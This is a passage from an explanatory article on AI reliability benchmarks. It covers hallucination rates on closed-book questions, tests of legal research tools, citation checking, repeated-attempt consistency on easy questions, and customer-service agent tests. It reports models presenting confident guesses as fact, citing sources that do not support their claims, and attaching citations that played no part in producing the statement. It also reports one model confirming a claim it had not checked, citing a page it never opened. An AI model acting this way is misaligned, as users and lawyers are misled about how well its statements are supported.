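| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 44 | 19% |
| Late 2026, v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 67 | 12% |

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes the model's lead to its accuracy, which was 14 points higher than that of Grok 4, the previous best on that measure. But Gemini 3 Pro got more questions wrong than Claude 4.1 Opus, the model it overtook.

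Gemini 3.1 Pro, the successor to Gemini 3 Pro, is the best evidence in the table that earlier models had guessed needlessly. Its hallucination rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. At the time, Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 56% and a net score of 16, and Gemini 3.1 Pro an accuracy of 55% and a net score of 33. The newer model therefore gave 18 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and only one fewer right answer.

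Google's next step, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Argon, lowered accuracy more. Accuracy fell by 5 points and the error share by about 14, so Argon avoided roughly three wrong answers for each right one it lost. The two models differ in more than their willingness to guess, so this ratio is only a rough measure of the trade-off. Still, it fits the expectation that a developer can remove the wildest guesses with almost no loss of accuracy, and then has to give up answers that were more often right.

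GPT-5.5 ranked first for accuracy on *AA-Omniscience* in April 2026, at 57%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the highest net score until Claude Fable 5 overtook it in June. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5 scored 40 at first, mainly because of its higher accuracy. By late August, Artificial Analysis listed it at 43. It changed the grading model that month, which may explain the difference.

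Anthropic's next release, Fable 5.1, answered 1.8 more questions per hundred correctly than Fable 5 but also 1.8 more wrongly, so its net score stayed the same. It was the worse model for any user who sets the penalty for a wrong answer above the 1 point earned for a correct one. Claude Opus 5 had a hallucination rate of 50%, which *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* puts at 14 points above its predecessor's. Its overall result still rose by 7 points, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

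From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, accuracy rose from 67% to 79% and the error share fell from 24% to 12%. Part of this improvement may come from the corrected questions in v1.1, because the figures for Fable 5.1 are from the old version. But most models score lower on v1.1, so the corrections are unlikely to explain all of it. OpenAI's models also improved from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, both tested on the old version. Their accuracy rose from 39% to 63%, and their error share fell from about 49% to 19%.

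When a model learns a fact it used to guess wrong, its accuracy rises and it gives fewer wrong answers, so there is no trade-off between the two. Larger models tend to be more accurate on this test, but a model may be able to improve without storing more facts. *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts they can't directly recall* (Dickson, 2026) describes a study by Google Research and the Technion, an Israeli university, in which GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts tested but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. Longer reasoning now adds little for Fable 5.2, whose accuracy rises only from 77% at the high setting to 79% at the maximum.

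The scores for the Fable models also include some answers from other models. When Anthropic's safety filters flag a question, its software can pass that question to a Claude Opus model. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, this happened on about 8% of the tasks in the Intelligence Index, mostly scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. A customer using the same software would get the same mixture of answers.

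### What a closed-book test leaves out

AA-Omniscience measures what models can recall, but many products let them search the web or read a company's files. A model that recalls facts well may still do poorly at these tasks. In an informal fact-checking test, The Decoder found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, then the leader on AA-Omniscience, verified only about a quarter of the statements and did much worse than Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

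The questions are in English and come mostly from American, British and other English-language sources. They ask for short, exact answers, so the test doesn't measure how many false claims appear in a long report. They are also difficult by design, so error shares should be lower for everyday questions.

An overall score can hide large differences between subjects. When the test launched, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. A hospital that chose the model with the highest overall score would not have chosen the best one for health questions.

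Artificial Analysis runs each question once. In a sample of models, the net score barely changed over ten repetitions, so one run is enough to rank them. But a model's answers can change between runs even when its score doesn't, because errors on some questions can replace errors on others.

The closed-book format also undervalues abstention. "I don't know" earns no points on the test, but in a product with a search tool it can be the signal to look something up. A model that confidently misremembers a fact gives no such signal. *AA-Omniscience* suggests that models with limited knowledge and low hallucination rates may suit such products particularly well.

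## Search, cited sources and legal research tools

On short factual questions, web search removes most of the errors that models make when answering from memory. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-thinking with search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly. About 3% of that test is faulty, so there is little room for improvement. The long, sourced answers that lawyers and researchers need are much harder to get right.

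### How retrieval works and where it fails

Most products that give a model documents to work from use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The software converts the user's question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that roughly captures its meaning. It compares the embedding with those of the documents in a database, and often searches by keyword too. It then pastes the best-matching passages into the prompt, and the model writes an answer from the question and the passages. In a chatbot with web search, the model writes the search queries itself and chooses which results to open.

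Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, give the example of asking a model what year a case was decided. A model working from memory may give a plausible but wrong year if the case is obscure. With retrieval, the software looks up the case and the model only has to copy the year.

When a model searches for documents and cites them, the search may miss the right document, the document may be wrong, the model may misread it, or the citation may not support the sentence it accompanies.

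Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by another judge. Its search had probably matched the word "judge" and the name of the plaintiff, William Luther. It should have returned nothing, but a search that ranks documents by similarity always has a closest match.

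A search can also find a relevant source that is out of date. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. The model searched once, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed the claim, citing an old article on PayPal's own site. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. In law, a document can become wrong when a higher court overrules it. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a later case that describes *Casey* and that no court has overturned.

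A research tool can find the right document and still misstate its contents. When Magesh and colleagues tested Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, one answer stated that, under *Robers v. United States*, a lender that receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the loan money. The Supreme Court held the opposite. Another answer presented a company's announcement about its users' intellectual property as a ruling by the court hearing a case against the company.

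A model may write a sentence from memory and attach a real source to it afterwards. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internals of a RAG model and found that its decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage had produced the statement. Magesh and colleagues suspected that Westlaw's tool added citations in a second pass and omitted citations to cases that Westlaw had flagged as overruled. Some of the tool's statements relied on overruled cases without naming them, so lawyers had no link to check for the claims most likely to be wrong.

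### Testing "hallucination-free" legal research

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that RAG reduced hallucinations in its research tool to "nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested both products in the spring of 2024, along with Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters tool. They published the final version of the study in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025.

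They registered 202 questions in advance so that they could not pick ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams, 70 concerned recent changes in the law or differences between jurisdictions, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise. One asked for support for the idea that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on someone's solar panels.

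The researchers graded every answer by hand and checked the sources of the correct ones. An answer that says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is "grounded" if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right. It is "misgrounded" if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, and "ungrounded" if it cites nothing. A hallucination is any answer that is incorrect or misgrounded, so a true statement that cites the wrong case counts as one. Refusals and ungrounded answers count as incomplete. Another grader independently graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time.

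The last column below leaves out incomplete answers and gives hallucinations as a share of the rest.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, complete answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on the same share of questions, but only because Ask Practical Law AI left most questions without a complete answer. It searched a library of practice guides that contained no court decisions or statutes. Almost half of its complete answers were wrong or cited sources that did not support them.

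Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more places for an error. Length explains only part of the difference in error rates. At a constant error rate per word, about 31% of Lexis+ AI's answers would contain an error if they were as long as Westlaw's, well below Westlaw's 44%.

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of retrieval, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. The tools were most accurate on questions with false premises and less accurate on everyday legal research, so trick questions do not explain their poor results.

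These figures describe products from 2024. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test and said "our promise is not perfection". It still promised that all linked citations would be free of hallucinations, a promise that holds only if "hallucination" means a case that doesn't exist.

### A legal memo with 57 requirements

In May 2026, Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, released a newer test of legal work called the Legal Agent Benchmark. The model receives a set of files and has to produce a finished document. In an example described by LawNext (2026), one company is buying another for $458 million. The model has to search eight contracts for clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, assess the risk and draft a memo for the board. The grading scheme has 57 criteria, and the model gets no credit unless it meets all of them.

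*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 7.1% of tasks. By November, Gemini 4 Argon passed 27.1% of tasks and met 96.3% of the individual criteria in the version run by the testing company Vals AI (*HLAB-Vals-1.1*, 2026). The gap between Argon's two figures follows from the same arithmetic as pass^k. A model with an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each of 57 criteria would meet all of them only 12% of the time. Argon did better, either because its failures cluster in certain tasks or because many tasks have fewer criteria.

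The criteria cover facts and citations as well as legal analysis and structure. A whole memo can therefore fail because of one invented fact or one missing clause, while an invented detail that no criterion covers may go unnoticed. A pass rate of 27% doesn't mean that 73% of the memos contained hallucinations. Faulty criteria also lower the score. Before the November run, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no answer could satisfy, so as many as 17 of the 120 tasks had been impossible to pass.

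Vals AI supplies all the documents for its legal tasks and turns off internet access, so a failed web search can't explain the errors. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the best score on AA-Omniscience's closed-book questions, passed only 5% of the tasks and ranked 37th of 44 models. Remembering facts and working accurately from documents may be quite different abilities, but the software around the model matters too. In the July test reported in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), which used different software and a different grader, Fable 5.2's predecessor, Claude Fable 5, ranked first, passing 14.2% of tasks and meeting 93.6% of criteria.

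In Harvey's first results, agents that checked a draft and then revised it had an average pass rate 1.5 percentage points higher than agents that did not. That is a large difference when the best model's pass rate is 7.1%, though the agents that revised may have been better in other ways.

The benchmark tests models in a common setup, so it doesn't show how accurate Lexis+ AI or Westlaw's tool is today.

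### Checking the claim as well as the reference

*HalluHard* tests whether sources support what a model says in a longer conversation. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations, which a model is unlikely to remember in detail. After each of the first two answers, a second model plays the user and asks a follow-up question. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

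For the first three subjects, another model splits each answer into claims, and the software samples five of them. For each claim, the software searches for the cited source, downloads the full text, including PDFs, and selects the most relevant passages. A grading model then checks whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. In one case, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

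Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the grader checks each whole answer for packages, functions or commands that don't exist. The hallucination rate is the share of sampled claims that fail or, for programming, the share of answers with at least one such error. The table shows the rate without search, then with it.

| | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
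| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% → 33% | 84% → 30% | 86% → 29% | 26% → 29% | 60% → 30% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 34% → 36% | 75% → 53% | 74% → 49% | 32% → 16% | 54% → 38% |

Search helped most in research and medicine. It made little difference to GPT-5.2-thinking in law, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse at programming with search than without it.

The rates without search are high partly because the instructions require the model to cite sources from memory, so a true statement can fail because its reference is wrong. The grader also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims, it agreed with human judges 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, while the two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Grading errors of that size matter when the measured rate is 30%.

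Search removed most faulty references, but many claims were still not supported by the sources they cited. On the research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference fell from 39% to 7%, and the share unsupported by the source fell from 84% to 30%. For GPT-5.2-thinking, faulty references fell from 28% to 6% and unsupported claims from 74% to 52%. With search, about three quarters of Opus 4.5's hallucinated claims and nearly nine tenths of GPT-5.2-thinking's had a correct reference to a source that did not support them.

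Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. They also found that Claude cited encyclopedias much more often than GPT did, while GPT more often cited research papers. Opus 4.5 may therefore have had a lower rate partly because it chose sources that were easier to read.

### Fewer invented references

Both models in that table are several versions old, and some newer ones rarely invent references. In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of its citations were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to newer models for *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), a Stanford study of 50 well-known findings about language models. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation, though some other models still did.

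Queen and Zou classify invented citations as an "expired" finding, meaning that the effect has shrunk to a fifth of its original size or less. The original rate was 55%, so a rate of 11% or less would qualify. The best models are below that, and Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes their rates as at or approaching zero. But Queen and Zou classify hallucinations in niche subjects and invented software packages as effects that have only weakened.

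Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, found that academic search tools such as Elicit and Consensus almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers and use code to verify each citation. This is compatible with the results of *HalluHard*, because a real paper can still be cited for a claim it does not support, as Tay also found. Software can check whether a paper exists by looking up its title in an index, but checking whether the paper supports a claim requires reading and understanding it, which is harder to automate.

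Models may also be better at recognising that a paper doesn't exist than at recalling what an obscure one says. In a separate test of short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about invented papers and about real papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models abstained more often on the invented papers and made more errors on the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure paper leaves just enough trace in the training data to encourage a guess.

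Newer models invent fewer references, but those invented by older models are still in circulation. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 invented ones. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. Invented cases have also reached the courts. A search tool that retrieves one of these documents may repeat its false reference and cite the real document as the source.

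### Opening the page

Models often cite pages they have not opened. Owen Walters and colleagues tested this with 225 facts that changed after the models' training data ended, such as a footballer's club or a drug's official label. A model that relied on memory would usually give the old answer. GPT-5.6 Luna, using its own web search, opened no page in 54% of the runs in which it searched, and relied instead on the snippets, the few lines of text under each search result.

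Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six open-model setups the same fixed search results. Answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. These figures alone don't prove that opening the page helps, because models may open pages for some kinds of questions and not others. A second experiment gives better evidence. When gemma-4-31b had to find the right page itself, it accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport, all without opening a page. It accepted none when the researchers put the page in its prompt.

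Smaller models sometimes accepted outdated claims even with the page in the prompt. For example, qwen3-8b accepted 8 of 49, compared with 16 without the page. The researchers measured how strongly the model favoured each club at successive stages of its calculation. In its failures, the new club led at first but the old one overtook it in the final stages, so the page had influenced the model without overriding what it had learned in training.

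When Luna used its own search, its citations contradicted its answers only 2.6% of the time, far below the rates in *HalluHard*. Walters and colleagues used much simpler questions and counted a citation as bad only if the page contradicted the answer, whereas *HalluHard* also counts claims that the source doesn't mention.

Much of this looks like neglect rather than a trade-off between best and worst performance. Opening pages takes more time and computing, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it leads to fewer correct answers. Even repeating the question after each page the model opened, so that the retrieved text did not obscure the question, corrected 41 of 157 failed checks.

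## Easy questions asked repeatedly: Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind published in November 2026, consists of 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best models nearly always answer such a question correctly on a single attempt, but they are less reliable when they have to answer it and three close variants correctly every time.

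The 544 questions cover 20 basic skills, such as counting objects, sorting lists, following formatting rules and noticing that an event never happened. Images appear in 316 of the questions.

Kelly and colleagues first wrote "seed" questions for the exam. Each had to test one skill, need no expertise, and be so simple that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. At least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also had to answer it wrongly at least once in four attempts. They then wrote four variants of each seed by changing names, the order of clauses or the layout of the picture, and kept a variant only if a model failed it too.

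This produced 315 families of five questions. Four people answered each seed using only pen and paper or a plain notepad. The team discarded 64 families because fewer than three people had solved the seed, and another 115 because of ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers or similar faults. It then dropped one variant from each of the remaining 136 families, leaving four questions in each.

### Sixteen right answers in a row

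One published family of questions is about coloured lettering. The seed question asks for the colour of the second letter of every word in a picture, ignoring one-letter words (the answer is red, green, purple, orange, green, red). All four people solved it. The variants, each with its own picture, ask for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign (green, yellow, white, blue, blue), every vowel in a phrase (red, blue, green, black), and the second consonant of every word on a whiteboard (green, red, blue, green, blue).

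Each model answers each question six times, which gives an estimate of pass@4 and pass^4 for that question. Let a₁ to a₄ be the pass@4 estimates for the four questions in a family, and b₁ to b₄ the pass^4 estimates. Then

family pass@4 = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)(1 − a₄)

family pass^4 = b₁ × b₂ × b₃ × b₄

Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts, four at each question, is right. Family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 are right. The Family Reliability Gap is the difference between the two after each is averaged over the 136 families.

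Family pass^4 penalises even occasional errors heavily. Suppose a model answers three of the colour questions correctly in all six runs and the fourth in five of the six. It has given 23 right answers out of 24, but its family pass^4 is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 33%. If it gets the fourth question right in only three runs, its family pass^4 is zero.

### Results for 18 models

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models without search or other tools. The table shows the top five, followed by three others, each at its highest tested reasoning setting.

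| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
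| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models score 96% to 98% on a single attempt and 100% on family pass@4, but average only 85.8% on family pass^4. Across all 18 models, the Family Reliability Gap ranges from 7.6 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

Claude Fable 5.2, which leads AA-Omniscience, ranks ninth here. Part of its shortfall comes from attempts that produced no answer, mostly because a safety filter blocked the reply. Only Anthropic's models had this problem. Counting those attempts as correct would raise Fable 5.2 to 76.9% and Opus 5.5 to 67.4%.

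The gap is a poor measure of inconsistency for the best models because family pass@4 requires a right answer to only one of four different questions. A right answer about the whiteboard doesn't help someone who needs the colours in the neon sign. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% on family pass@4, even though the published figures imply that it got about 11 of the 544 questions wrong in all six runs. On individual questions, its pass@4 and pass^4 differ by only 0.4 points, so nearly all of its 7.6-point gap comes from questions it always gets wrong. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the two scores differ by 31 points, so that model is inconsistent even when asked the same question.

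### Random slips and repeated failures

If a model had the same chance p of answering every question correctly, and all its attempts were independent, it would get 16 in a row right with probability p^16. For GPT-6.2 Astra that is 0.978^16, or about 70%, well below the 92.4% observed. The failures must be clustered in fewer families than they would be if they were independent.

A second calculation, which Kelly and colleagues use as their baseline, shows where the failures cluster. Raising pass^4 to the fourth power allows for failures that recur on the same question, but treats the four questions in a family as independent.

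| | All 16 attempts independent | Only the four questions independent | Observed family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 70% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | under 1% | 8% | 18.6% |

For the three stronger models, failures cluster mostly on individual questions. When one of these models fails a question once, it is likely to fail it again, but only slightly more likely than usual to fail the other three questions in the family. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one question. This suggests that failures usually come from a particular picture or wording rather than from a skill the model lacks altogether.

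Asking again helps more when a model's errors are random slips than when it keeps giving the same wrong answer. If a model answers a question correctly five times in six and slips at random, a majority vote over five attempts is right 96% of the time. If it is right only one time in six and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, the vote is right 4% of the time, which is worse than asking once. Four attempts raise Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's chance of at least one right answer from 69% to 84%, but raise GPT-6.2 Astra's by only 0.1 percentage points, and somebody still has to recognise which of the four answers is right.

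Attempts can also agree on a wrong answer, so agreement alone does not show that a system is reliable. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning from patient records, therefore reports separately how often all of a system's attempts agree on the right verdict and how often they all agree on a wrong one.

Consulting a different company's model helps less than it might, because models tend to fail the same questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three variants had 11 failures combined. Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall in family pass^4 across the 18 models to questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the other half to questions it got wrong only sometimes.

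### Misread pictures and the limits of reasoning

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). The high share of perception errors is partly explained by the fact that 58% of the questions include images. Claude Fable 5.2 labelled the causes, which could have biased the results because it was also one of the models tested. However, Gemini 4 Carbon assigned the same cause in 84% of cases and put the share of perception errors at 72%.

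By Fable 5.2's count, 40% of the wrong answers were off by one or had only one wrong element. In another 8%, the model accepted a false premise or gave the textbook solution to a well-known riddle whose key detail had been changed.

Longer reasoning helps with text much more than with pictures. Moving Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its family pass^4 from 63.1% to 80.5%. On mathematical and rule-following tasks it rose from 55% to 98%, but on vision tasks only from 67% to 70%. Averaged over the 18 models, more effort added 28.5 points on questions with strict constraints and 1.9 points on counting objects. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's score on vision tasks fell from 62% to 48%. A likely reason is that a model can catch a slip in a procedure by reasoning longer, but this helps little if it has misread the picture.

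With more reasoning effort, Carbon became more consistent, and its accuracy on a single attempt also rose, from 90.9% to 95.6%. It also needed far more computing, generating an average of 6,616 reasoning tokens per question at high effort, compared with 29 at low effort.

Not all of these failures are hallucinations. A model that says there are five mugs when there are four has presented a falsehood as fact, but it has misread its input, and the theory of rare facts in training data doesn't cover that kind of error. Breaking a formatting rule involves no false claim. Models also qualified some of their wrong answers. Anthropic's expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's.

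Humanity's First Exam gives no credit for admitting doubt. A model that says it can't make out a partly hidden key gets the same zero as one that miscounts the keys. So, like most of the tests Kalai and colleagues surveyed, it rewards guessing.

### Why these are not everyday failure rates

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had failed, so the scores are a poor guide to how often models fail at simple requests in general. The everyday failure rate is presumably lower. This selection affects the ranking less, because the team used none of the 18 ranked models to screen questions during writing, and 16 of them came out after the writing was finished. But answers from the tested models influenced the later quality check and the choice of which variant to drop. A newer model may also share weaknesses with a predecessor that the team used for screening.

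The questions are also slightly harder than the name suggests. The team removed every seed that two or more of the four people missed, yet a single person was still right only 90.8% of the time on the remaining seeds. The top 12 models all did better than that on a single attempt, though the people saw only the seeds. A person with 90.8% accuracy and independent errors would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. Real people's errors would probably cluster too, but the team did not test anyone repeatedly. The benchmark therefore shows that models are not perfectly reliable on easy questions, but not that they are less reliable than people. Restricting the benchmark to families whose seed all four people solved barely changes the gap, which then ranges from 7.0 to 80.6 points.

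If a reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong every time, which looks the same as a repeated failure. When Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the failures, it flagged only 3% of the wrong answers as possibly correct. But GPT-6.2 Astra's shortfall comes from about 11 questions, so three or four wrong reference answers would account for a good part of it.

The best score is already 92.4%, so the benchmark will soon need harder material. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that Google DeepMind is offering $50,000 in prizes to people who find additional simple tasks that leading models fail.

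### Customer service agents and the origin of pass^k

The idea of counting only repeated success comes from τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues built in 2024 to test customer service agents. The agent talks to a customer played by another model, follows a written policy, and looks up or changes records for a shop or an airline. τ-bench then compares the resulting database with the one correct outcome.

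In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can do only one, she wants whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The agent has to return the bottle, leave the other items alone and tell her both amounts. The model playing the customer words her messages differently each time, so repeated runs also test whether the agent can handle the variation.

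GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on an average attempt but only about 25% in all eight attempts. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success and the attempts had been independent, it would have completed about 2% in all eight. The actual figure was higher because the failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of this kind, with 507 tasks from retail, travel, insurance, banking and consulting. Each model attempted each task 20 times. Two models with almost the same average had very different patterns of failure.

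| | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 71% | 47% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57% | 94% | 18% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

These two models resemble the steady and erratic agents imagined in the opening section, so GPT-6 Astra suits unattended work and Kimi-K3 suits work that someone checks and can restart. Restarting is harder in a real business than in this test, where the software restores the database before each attempt, because a shop can't undo a refund to the wrong customer by rerunning the task.

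Other agent tests found both kinds of failure. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' pass@3 scores were two to three times their pass^3 scores. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran 87 tasks five times with an agent based on Claude Sonnet. The agent passed 24 of them at least once but only 12 every time, so a single-run leaderboard could count twice as many successes as the agent can reliably repeat. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), failures on one group of analytical tasks kept recurring, and 11 of 13 agents got no task in that group right on all three attempts.

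### Whether consistency has kept pace with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on every task in GAIA, which consists of research tasks that require web browsing and work with files, and in a corrected part of τ-bench. Accuracy rose substantially over the period. Overall reliability, which includes calibration and how well models handle rewordings and faults, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents still often failed tasks that they solved in another run.

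A low score on Rabanser and colleagues' measure of consistent outcomes can be less bad than it looks, because the measure also rewards consistent failure. For a task that an agent solves in a share p of its runs, the score is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now solves it in four runs out of five drops from 1 to 0.36, though users would prefer the new version. This may partly explain why smaller models often scored as well as larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason, that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more between runs. Pass^k does not reward consistent failure because it counts only repeated success.

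The newest models suggest that consistency can improve quickly. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, accuracy on a single attempt at Humanity's First Exam rose by 8 points and family pass^4 by 24, from 49.7% to 73.7%. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra are about equally likely to solve a question at least once in four attempts (97.9% and 98.0%), but GPT-6.2 Astra's family pass^4 is 9 points higher, and it used about half as many reasoning tokens. The margins of error on those two family scores are 4 and 6 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. OpenAI nevertheless appears to have made the model more consistent without reducing its peak performance, as one would expect if consistency had previously been neglected rather than sacrificed for peak performance. The results for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 on business tasks could suggest a trade-off, since the steadier model solved fewer tasks at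 least once, but the two models differ in too many other ways to tell.

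## The same task given over several messages

People using a chatbot often start with a vague request and add the details in later messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models the same tasks both in one complete message and in pieces over several. On average, the models scored 39% lower when the task came in pieces. Scores fell somewhat in their best runs and far more in their worst.

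### Splitting a task into pieces

One of the tasks is a school mathematics problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it will take him to have 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is 5 hours. The split version has five pieces. The first is the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The others add that he is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60 and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

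GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has all the pieces of the task and reveals at most one per message, choosing whichever fits the conversation best. The model under test isn't told that more details are coming. The conversation ends when the model answers correctly or the user has nothing left to reveal, and the model is scored on its best attempt. This scoring favours the split version, because a model that gets the whole task in one message has only one attempt.

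The experiment used 90 to 120 instructions for each of six tasks. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times per model and condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. The table shows average scores for four of the models, first with one message and then with several.

| | Python code | Database queries | Software commands | Mathematics | Table captions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
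| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 → 68 | 97 → 44 | 98 → 36 | 90 → 64 | 55 → 46 | 31 → 25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97 → 73 | 93 → 46 | 95 → 63 | 92 → 71 | 55 → 29 | 27 → 13 |
| o3 | 86 → 53 | 92 → 35 | 90 → 60 | 82 → 63 | 40 → 22 | 31 → 27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27 → 22 | 64 → 26 | 83 → 46 | 64 → 37 | 14 → 13 | 8 → 3 |

Strong models lost about as large a share of their scores as weak ones. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

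### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues measure the best case by a model's 90th-percentile score over repeated runs of an instruction, which they call aptitude. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and the 10th percentile. Suppose a model gets these scores in ten runs of one instruction:

- One message: 80, 80, 85, 85, 90, 90, 90, 90, 95, 95
- Several messages: 20, 20, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 80, 90, 90

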